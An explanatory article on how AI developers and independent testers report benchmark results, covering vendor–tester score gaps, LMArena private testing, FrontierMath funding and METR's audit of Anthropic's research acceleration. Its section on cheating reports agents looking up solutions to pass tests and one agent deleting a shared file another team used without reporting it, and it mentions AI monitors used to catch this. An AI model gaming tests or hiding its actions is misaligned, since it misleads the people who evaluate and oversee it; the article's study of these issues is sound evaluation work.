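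Other rows contain larger discrepancies. Anthropic reports 26.9% for Opus 5 on AutomationBench, a test of routine business tasks, while Meta reports 50.3%. Meta's figure is even higher than the 40.0% that Anthropic later advertised for the newer Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol also scores far higher in Meta's table (46.7%) than in Anthropic's (19.6%), so the likely cause is a different version of the test or different scoring rules, not Anthropic understating its old model. A chart should not combine scores from the two tables, because the gaps between them probably reflect these differences in testing.

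Even models from the same company can rank differently in different sources. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) gives Sonnet 5.5 a score of 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which would put it ahead of the larger Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Snorkel AI lists Sonnet 5.5 at 61.8% and Opus 5.5 at 64.8%. Without the settings for all four runs, a customer can't tell which order is right.

### Which benchmarks companies highlight

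Baack and colleagues found that companies mostly report different tests. This is a bigger obstacle to comparing models than differences in set-up. They studied 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They chose developers whose models ranked highly on a public leaderboard and appeared in Stanford University's list of notable models. For each release, they read the main announcement and recorded every benchmark it mentioned, counting different versions of a test's scoring as one benchmark unless the test's logic had changed.

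The announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (39%) appeared in only one model's announcement. Only about 17 appeared in announcements from more than half of the developers. The most common benchmark, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics contest, appeared in 47% of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in about a quarter.

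Companies also disagree about what the shared tests measure. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of programming, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others put it under headings such as reasoning, and some developers changed the heading from one model to the next.

Companies create at least some of the tests they use. The developers had helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and OpenAI alone had created 10. Companies also kept citing a popular test after researchers found errors in it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it had checked in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the exam came out after that report.

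Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" more than as standard measurements. The low overlap is solid evidence that announcements are a poor basis for comparing models, but weaker evidence of cherry-picking. A developer might be the only one to use a test because the test is new or because its model does something unusual, such as understanding audio. To show cherry-picking, researchers would need to know which results the companies left out. The study also excluded technical reports, where companies often publish longer lists of scores.

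### Llama 4 and the LMArena leaderboard

A seller can also make choices on a test that somebody else runs. LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings that GDPval-AA uses. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an LMArena rating of 1417, which put it in second place.

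The rating was for a different version from the one people could download. Meta had tuned the rated version for conversation and called it an "experimental chat version" in its announcement. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that readers could judge the answers, and updated its rules to require fair and reproducible evaluations. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained on test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

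Later that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena in the months before the launch. A few large companies could test many versions this way and publish only the score they liked. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from the site's contests, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. A company with more data can learn more about what voters like. The paper recommended that LMArena limit private testing and stop companies from withdrawing scores.

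LMArena disputed some of the figures and the conclusion. It argued that any developer could submit several versions, and that choosing the one people prefer is a sensible way to improve a product. It saw no point in publishing scores for models that nobody outside the company could use. But it agreed to change how it selects models for contests, mark retired models clearly and state openly that developers may test several versions. If a developer had tested ten or more versions in parallel, LMArena would label the chosen model's score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 votes after the release.

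### The best of 27 equal versions

The provisional label deals with the problem that the winning version's lead is partly luck, or entirely luck if the versions are all equally good. The same problem arises when a company uses an internal suite to choose among training runs.

Suppose 27 versions have exactly the same ability, and a test measures each one with an independent random error. The chance that any one version scores more than two standard errors above its true level is only about 2.3%. With 27 versions, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 47%. On average:

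expected best score = true level + 2.0 × standard error

The multiplier grows slowly. It is 1.2 for five versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for 100.

With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models on LMArena, the standard error of a model's win rate is about 0.9 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point equals about seven rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 6.3. The best of 27 equal versions would appear about 13 points too high. Singh and colleagues found noise of roughly this size when they submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069.

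Thirteen points can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard, but they can't explain a fall from 2nd to 32nd. Most of that drop must reflect a real difference between the version Meta tuned for conversation and the one it released. LMArena was right that luck was a small part of the problem, but its main remedy addressed only luck. The simplest rule, that the model on the leaderboard must be the model customers get, would have helped more in this case.

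New votes reduce the error from luck because they were not used in the selection. If LMArena combined 2,000 new votes with the original 3,000, about 8 of the 13 points would remain. After 27,000 new votes, only about one point would remain. Counting only votes from after the release would remove the bias at once.

Luck affects scores more on a small benchmark. A score of 30% on Terminal-Bench-Science has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If a company tested 27 equally capable versions of a model at that level, the best would typically score more than 36%, and the company could truthfully report that result.

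### The case for tests run by the seller

Sellers have some advantages as testers. They have the model for weeks or months before anyone else, and they need results during that period to decide whether it is safe to release. METR (2026), by comparison, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before launch and used five tasks in its evaluation. Without published results from sellers' tests, customers would know very little about a new model on the day it came out.

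The seller also knows how to get the best results from its product. An outside tester may use a harness that handles long conversations badly, as ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest, and so underestimate what the model can do. Such underestimates matter most for safety tests, which try to establish what a skilled user could get the model to do. A customer who plans to use the default settings needs a score measured with those settings.

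A seller can also more easily afford to repeat a test until the random error is small, because it pays only for the computing. At customer prices, running Terminal-Bench-Science cost about $7,000 for Opus 5 and $14,000 for Fable 5, according to Snorkel AI. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* puts the cost of running its own set of tests on that model at about $8,700. Artificial Analysis includes the effort setting and the fallback in the name of each result, and any seller could do the same for free.

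A company that exaggerates risks embarrassment, because rivals, customers and journalists have reasons to check its claims. Llama 4's fall on LMArena drew more attention than its original rating. This pressure seems to have some effect. Anthropic lowered its published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding that the model had reached some answers in unintended ways, and its figure for Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science was lower than the one on the public leaderboard. Epoch AI has found that the scores companies report on GPQA mostly hold up.

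The threat of embarrassment deters exaggeration only if outsiders can run the test. Anyone with enough money can repeat Terminal-Bench-Science, and anyone could download Llama 4 and discover that it was a different model from the one tested. A company that exaggerates a score on its internal task suite faces much less risk, because outsiders don't have the tasks or the settings.

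## How do independent testers check a launch claim, and what have they found?

In an independent evaluation, someone who doesn't sell the model runs the test and reports the result. Independent testers include non-profits such as Epoch AI, METR and ARC Prize, companies such as Artificial Analysis, and government institutes in the United States and Britain. Sometimes they repeat a test from a launch announcement to see whether they get the same score. They also run tests that the seller left out or never tried.

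### The steps of a check

Checking a reported score takes five steps:

1. Get access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model. For a closed model, the tester pays to send questions to the company's servers, as customers do, or asks for early access.
2. Choose a harness and an effort setting, and use them for every model as far as possible.
3. Run the test several times and average the scores.
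4. Calculate the standard error of the average.
5. Compare the average with the company's figure, and see whether chance could explain the gap.

Epoch AI runs its tests in Inspect, free software from the UK government. It keeps each model's default temperature, a setting for how much the answers vary between attempts, and runs most models 16 times on short tests. When a request fails for technical reasons, Artificial Analysis retries it up to 30 times, and a person reviews any question that still fails.

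Scoring rules can greatly affect a model's score. Epoch AI gives no credit for a multiple-choice answer unless the model writes it in the required form, such as "Answer: B". An older model, Yi-34B-Chat, scored 15% on a test where random guessing would score 25%, because it often got the format wrong. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes the records that let readers spot such cases: the prompt, the model's response and the score for each question.

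### Eight scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI checked eight companies' reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, against its own results. It took the best model it had tested from each company and looked up the reported score, usually in the company's launch material.

| Model | Reported | Measured | Standard error | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.55 |
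| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 |

The last column is the gap divided by the standard error:

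z = (reported score − measured score) ÷ standard error

For GPT-5, z is (85.7 − 84.5) ÷ 2.2, or about 0.55. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 59% of the time. By convention, a gap is significant only if that figure is below 5%, which requires a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. None of the eight gaps is close to either threshold, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare.

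This is good evidence against large exaggerations, but the test would usually miss small ones. With a typical standard error of 2.7 points, only a gap of more than about five points is statistically significant. Even if the test's assumptions hold, it would detect a company adding three points to its score only about a fifth of the time.

Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's. If higher and lower were equally likely, six or more would be higher about 14% of the time, so this could easily be luck. But one of the two exceptions was Mistral, which had not reported a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used another tester's result that Mistral had endorsed. Without Mistral, six of seven scores were higher, which would happen by luck about 6% of the time, and the average gap was 1.1 points. The companies may well have a slight advantage, perhaps because each one chose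 settings that suited its model.

The standard error also makes the test too lenient, because it combines two kinds of variation:

(standard error)² = (variation between questions)² + (variation between attempts)² ÷ number of runs

Variation between questions is how much the score might change with a different set of 198 questions. It matters for estimating how well GPT-5 answers science questions in general. But OpenAI and Epoch AI used the same questions, so if those questions happen to suit GPT-5, both scores rise and the gap between them stays the same.

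A single run at GPT-5's level would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. If Epoch AI averaged 16 runs of GPT-5, as it does for most models, the error fell only to 2.2. These two figures imply about 2.2 points of variation between questions and 1.4 between attempts. Only the variation between attempts is relevant to the check. If OpenAI reported a single run, a gap of more than about 2.8 points would be significant, and GPT-5's 1.2-point gap would still pass. If OpenAI also averaged 16 runs, the threshold would be about one point, and GPT-5 would fail. A difference of 1.2 points hardly matters to a customer, but a stricter check could have detected it.

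The table also leaves out a mismatch that Epoch AI had already found, because the eight-company comparison used only one model from each company and Anthropic's was Claude Opus 4.1. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch AI measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is 3.3 standard errors, far more than chance would explain. Epoch AI thinks the two tests used different settings, but it couldn't identify the difference because published scores often omit the prompt and temperature.

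### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Most rivals scored around 2% at the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version OpenAI had released and got about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* gives several possible reasons for the lower score. ARC Prize, which had tested an early version of o3 on its own benchmark, said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and product use. It added that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI likewise said the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use. The problems may also have differed, as the earlier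 set had 180 and Epoch AI's had 290.

The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. A model that solves 25% of 180 problems solves 45. If the larger set includes the original 180, that model would score at least 15.5% on it, even if it failed every new problem. The rest of the gap probably comes from the change of model and the smaller computing budget. OpenAI's claim may have been accurate for the model it tested in December, which it never released to customers.

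OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI was still preparing that set when it published the explanation.

Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that the company had funded the math benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know. The public learned of the funding only when OpenAI announced its record score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A model that had memorised the solutions would probably have scored far more than 25%, so the score gives little reason to suspect cheating. But Epoch AI can't share the problems without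 OpenAI's written permission, so other testers can't easily check either result.

### What outside testers add

Launch announcements mostly describe what a new model does well. Outside testers also report what the results cost, how often the model guesses and where it does worse than earlier models.

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index, with office work, programming, science and general knowledge each counting for a quarter. It also calculates a cost per task by dividing the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra cost only about 60% more per task at maximum effort, because it used fewer tokens. Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on the index, and cost $3.26 per task compared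 with $7.63 for Fable 5.1.

One of the nine tests, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 factual questions and measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines the other 10. Its hallucination rate is the 30 wrong answers divided by the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 75%. Astra's rate was 51%, much lower than Sol's 92%, but it still gave a wrong answer instead of declining on about half of the questions it didn't get right. A model could reach 0% by declining every question, so the index also scores accuracy and gives it twice as much weight.

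In the same tests, Astra did worse than Sol at some tasks. It scored about 45 rating points lower on GDPval-AA, the ranking based on professional tasks. On the programming test DeepSWE, it scored 68% and Sol scored 72%, whereas OpenAI reported 74.1% for Astra, the newer model, and 72.7% for Sol. Differences in the harness could explain the discrepancy, but customers can't safely assume that Astra is better at such work.

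ARC Prize verifies scores on its ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games by running the models itself on unpublished games. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize published Astra's 62.7% on launch day alongside the 99.9% that OpenAI advertised, with results for every effort setting it had tried. Willison noted that Claude Fable 5 had no published result on the test. Astra's record therefore didn't show that it was ahead of its main competitor.

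METR's time horizon expresses scores in a unit that people understand, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, the curve doesn't fall to 50% within the range of task lengths tested, and any exact figure is guesswork. This has already happened, and URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of a METR report from May, puts the limit of METR's tasks at a horizon of just over two days.

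### How often models cheat

An agent can pass a test by cheating, for example by looking up a published solution. According to the summary of METR's report, 16% of successes on its hard tasks involved cheating. A score that counts these successes overstates what the model can do.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined how 22 models did on 23 cybersecurity tasks. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Earlier audits of similar tests had found cheating in only 0.3% of records and 3.4% of successes. Telling the models not to cheat, and that they would fail if they did, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Kouremetis also points out that Anthropic had reported a pass rate near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a security benchmark without checking for cheating. The study covers only one kind of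 task, but it is a good reason to ask whether a company has read the records behind its score.

Reading the full record of a model's reasoning and actions by hand every time would take too long, so the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to do it. The institute's researchers check the monitor against cases that people have identified, and treat the monitor's count as a minimum because it can miss some cases.

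Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures cheating directly. Its test has 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of them. An agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps the scenarios private and gives the share of runs in which each model cheated:

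| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from Faisal's article. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck, but the gap between the two OpenAI models means little, because it would amount to three runs even if each model had 1,000. Readers also can't use these rates to correct a model's score on another test, because a model may cheat more when the task is harder or the answer is online.

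### DeepSeek V4 Pro

A company can report accurate scores and still give a misleading impression of how its model compares with others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found this when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results made the model look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) placed it near GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

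CAISI ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It first reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond to check that it had set up the model correctly. It then tested the model on nine benchmarks in five areas. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. The table compares the results with those for Opus 4.6.

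| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private puzzles) | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (private programming test) | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% |

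DeepSeek's model is level or ahead on most of the science and mathematics tests. It is 14 to 17 points behind on the last three, which DeepSeek's report did not include. CAISI gives each of the five areas equal weight, so these three of the nine benchmarks make up half of the total. On CAISI's combined scale, DeepSeek's model scores 800 and Opus 4.6 scores 999. A 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance, Opus has about 75%.

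DeepSeek may have trained its model mainly for the kinds of tests that appear in launch announcements, or the model may be weaker at puzzles and long tasks. Either way, the eight-month figure depends on how much weight those abilities deserve, and a customer who needs help with mathematics would see no lag.

CAISI also has an interest in the outcome, because it belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as a competitor. Committing to the benchmarks in advance limits bias but does not remove it, because CAISI chose the benchmarks. CAISI still called DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

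CAISI and UK AISI ran only a few tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, whose weights were not yet public (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. Its overall cybersecurity rating is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error is wider than for other models.

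### A ranking that changed within days

Outside rankings also depend on which tests the tester includes. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 as the world's most intelligent model. On the Intelligence Index, however, Artificial Analysis initially found its performance similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis then updated the index twice:

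| Results | Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol | Compared with Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | Little or none | – |
| September 4 | 4 points | Behind |
| September 9 | 6 points | Level |

Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond in the first update because leading models had saturated it. It also added a test of long office projects, on which Claude models did best, and a test of reading long documents, on which OpenAI's models did best. In the next update, it added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its own version of AutomationBench, and Astra came first on both.

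Artificial Analysis had planned these changes for a later version of the index, and there is no sign that it made them to help OpenAI. The later results are probably the better guide, because replacing a saturated test with a harder one should widen the gaps between strong models. But a customer who checked the index on launch day would have concluded that Astra was barely an improvement, though a week later it was tied for first place.

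Companies care a great deal about their rank on the index. When Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 overtook all of Google's models, Meta's chief AI officer mocked Google with "gemini who?", according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Competition for rank gives developers a reason to train for the tests in the index. To make this harder, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private tests to 40% in its September 4 update.

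### Testers' own settings

Testers make the same kinds of choices as sellers, though with less reason to favour one model. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in its Intelligence Index and 56% in a separate index for programming tools, where Astra runs in OpenAI's Codex. CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, harness and token limits.

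Scoring rules can matter far more. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 19.6% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's table, 46.7% in Meta's and 60% in Artificial Analysis' version. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, but none if the model does something the task forbids. Requiring complete success would produce much lower scores, which may explain at least some of the difference. An outside score is therefore most useful for comparing models that the same tester ran in the same way.

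AI judges may also be biased, since they come from the companies whose models they grade. Artificial Analysis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge its test of office projects. Using all three limits the effect of any one judge scoring its own company's style higher, but models from other companies are graded without a judge from their own company.

### Who pays for the tests

Many testers have financial ties to the companies they test. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that the organization gets most of its money from donors, including a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's projects include a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, and Google DeepMind and xAI have paid for model evaluations. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and chip stocks.

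Epoch AI looks for projects that leave it free to publish its findings. It has promised to disclose sponsorship and access to test data, which it failed to do promptly with FrontierMath. The low score it reported for o3 is some evidence of its independence, since OpenAI was paying for more FrontierMath problems at the time. Other testers disclose less. Vals AI's *About Vals* criticises benchmarks run by the companies that build the models, but doesn't name Vals AI's own funders or customers.

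Testers also depend, less obviously, on companies for early access. A company can choose which testers get a model before launch, and a tester with early results gets more attention than one who publishes weeks later. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt calling the model "the best model we've ever tested". A tester might hold back criticism to keep such access, although ARC Prize published the lower score on the same day.

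### The rising cost of testing

Testing has become expensive because models now work for longer on each task. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 testing limit while scoring only 1.5%, and that ARC Prize would introduce a spending cap for each game. Astra's run with the standard harness later cost $26,000. A cap makes testing affordable, but it can lower the score of a model that would have finished the game with a larger budget.

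Harder tests also cost more to run. Artificial Analysis put Astra's cost per task at $3.26 in September and later at $6.24, although the price per token hadn't changed. A cheaper set of tasks would separate the best models less well.

Writing the tests also costs money. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a question separates leading models only if it is close to the limit of what they can do. As models improve, fewer experts can write such questions, so each new one costs more. Lambert (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much more about raising scores than anyone does about writing meaningful tests.

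Esposito and Zhang add that the people who pay for a good test get only part of its value. Suppose a new benchmark would be worth $10 million to buyers, governments and researchers combined, but its maker could earn only $2 million from it. If it cost $3 million to build, a private company wouldn't build it, even though the total benefit would exceed the cost. They propose public or charitable funding for tests with secret questions, published procedures and independent management. They assume rather than prove that the cost of questions rises rapidly, but this fits the history of FrontierMath Tier 4, which took weeks of work per problem and lasted fourteen months.

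Testers can't reach some models, and more money would not solve that. Epoch AI's own tests leave out models that a company uses only internally, and these can be well ahead of the ones on sale. Anthropic's best unreleased model was about seven points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's private index, and outsiders can't run the model to check. METR's work inside Anthropic is a rare exception to this lack of access.

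## Can outsiders check evidence that a company will not publish?

Between August and October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed its staff to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speed-up came from using AI in research. Public benchmarks can help with the first question but not the second. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies. Governments have reasons to want that evidence. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the automation of AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise".

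### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team worked from August 12 to October 29 and was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team did about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Donors fund METR, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic for money, though it can see the records only with the company's permission.

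*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves, so it had to rely on Anthropic's tests of them. The work was closer to an audit of a company's books than to an independent evaluation.

The records still contained information that outsiders could not learn from a launch, such as when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. With these dates, METR could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the others.

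### How much faster the index rose

METR measured the change with the AECI, Anthropic's private capability index. The table gives METR's estimates of how fast scores have risen since October 2025 compared with the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
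| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval allows for errors in the models' scores, but not for the choice of models or the method of analysis. Brinsa explains that the estimate depends heavily on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. This assumption determines how much ability an extra point on a nearly saturated test represents, and Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated. Most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The index is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it does not reliably show by how much.

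The unreleased models also affect the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier estimate, without the newest internal models, was about 1.7. The released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Adding the internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 and made a single jump much less plausible. The strongest evidence for a lasting acceleration therefore comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

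One of METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers is that Anthropic's earlier progress was understated. If the index rose by 14 points a year before October 2025 and by 27 points a year afterwards, the later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one. If the true earlier rate was 19 points a year, the ratio is only 1.4, although the recent rate is the same.

Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models for benchmarks less than its competitors do. OpenAI's reasoning models raised the best scores quickly in 2024 and 2025. If tuning exaggerated those gains, the combined record overstates the earlier rate, and 1.9 is the better estimate. New tests that no developer could have tuned for would help decide between these explanations.

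METR's overall judgement also rests on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the conclusion.

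The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that progress may not have sped up as much on "messy" work, which is harder to define. AI researchers do plenty of messy work, such as deciding which experiment to run next, and a model that can run an experiment correctly may be no help with that decision.

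### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic used to make 100 units of progress a year and now makes 200, then on a simple reading AI accounts for 80 of the extra 100 units, and the company would make 120 without it. AI therefore makes research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (200 ÷ 120), even though the overall rate has doubled. A company that reports a "twofold" speed-up could mean either that its overall rate has doubled or that AI alone has doubled it, so readers have to check which.

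The 80% is a subjective estimate that METR calls substantially uncertain. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI were probably important in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

Brinsa describes some of the evidence from staff. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now try far more ideas. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

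Even if the employees were right, a twelvefold speedup in their own work would not let the company produce models twelve times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of them spent on work that AI speeds up and five waiting for training runs. AI cuts the five weeks of work to about 0.4 weeks, but the project still takes about 5.4 weeks, so the researchers finish it about 1.8 times as fast.

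*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Waiting for training runs could become one as other work gets faster. METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described early signs that this might change soon.

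### What METR could and could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. METR could also tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR writes that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help rival developers move faster.

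METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could not describe several key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing), or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore follow the outline of the AECI estimate, but they must take the finding about bottlenecks almost entirely on trust.

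Publishing all the evidence might not have produced agreement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them. Another team with the same records could in good faith have arrived at 1.5 or 2.5, so a second opinion is valuable even for readers who fully trust METR.

Bot Mutiny mentions two other problems that METR disclosed. One is that midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR had not reached a conclusion about this split, so there is no evidence that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But a company that can cancel part of an inspection can keep inspectors from finding bad results.

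The other problem was a conflict of interest. A member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, a pressure that exists whether or not its staff want jobs at Anthropic.

### The survey in the February risk report

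METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as "very low". Most of its tests of whether the model could work autonomously were saturated, so Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

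In May, METR criticised the survey for its small sample, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also miscounted one missing answer as a negative one.

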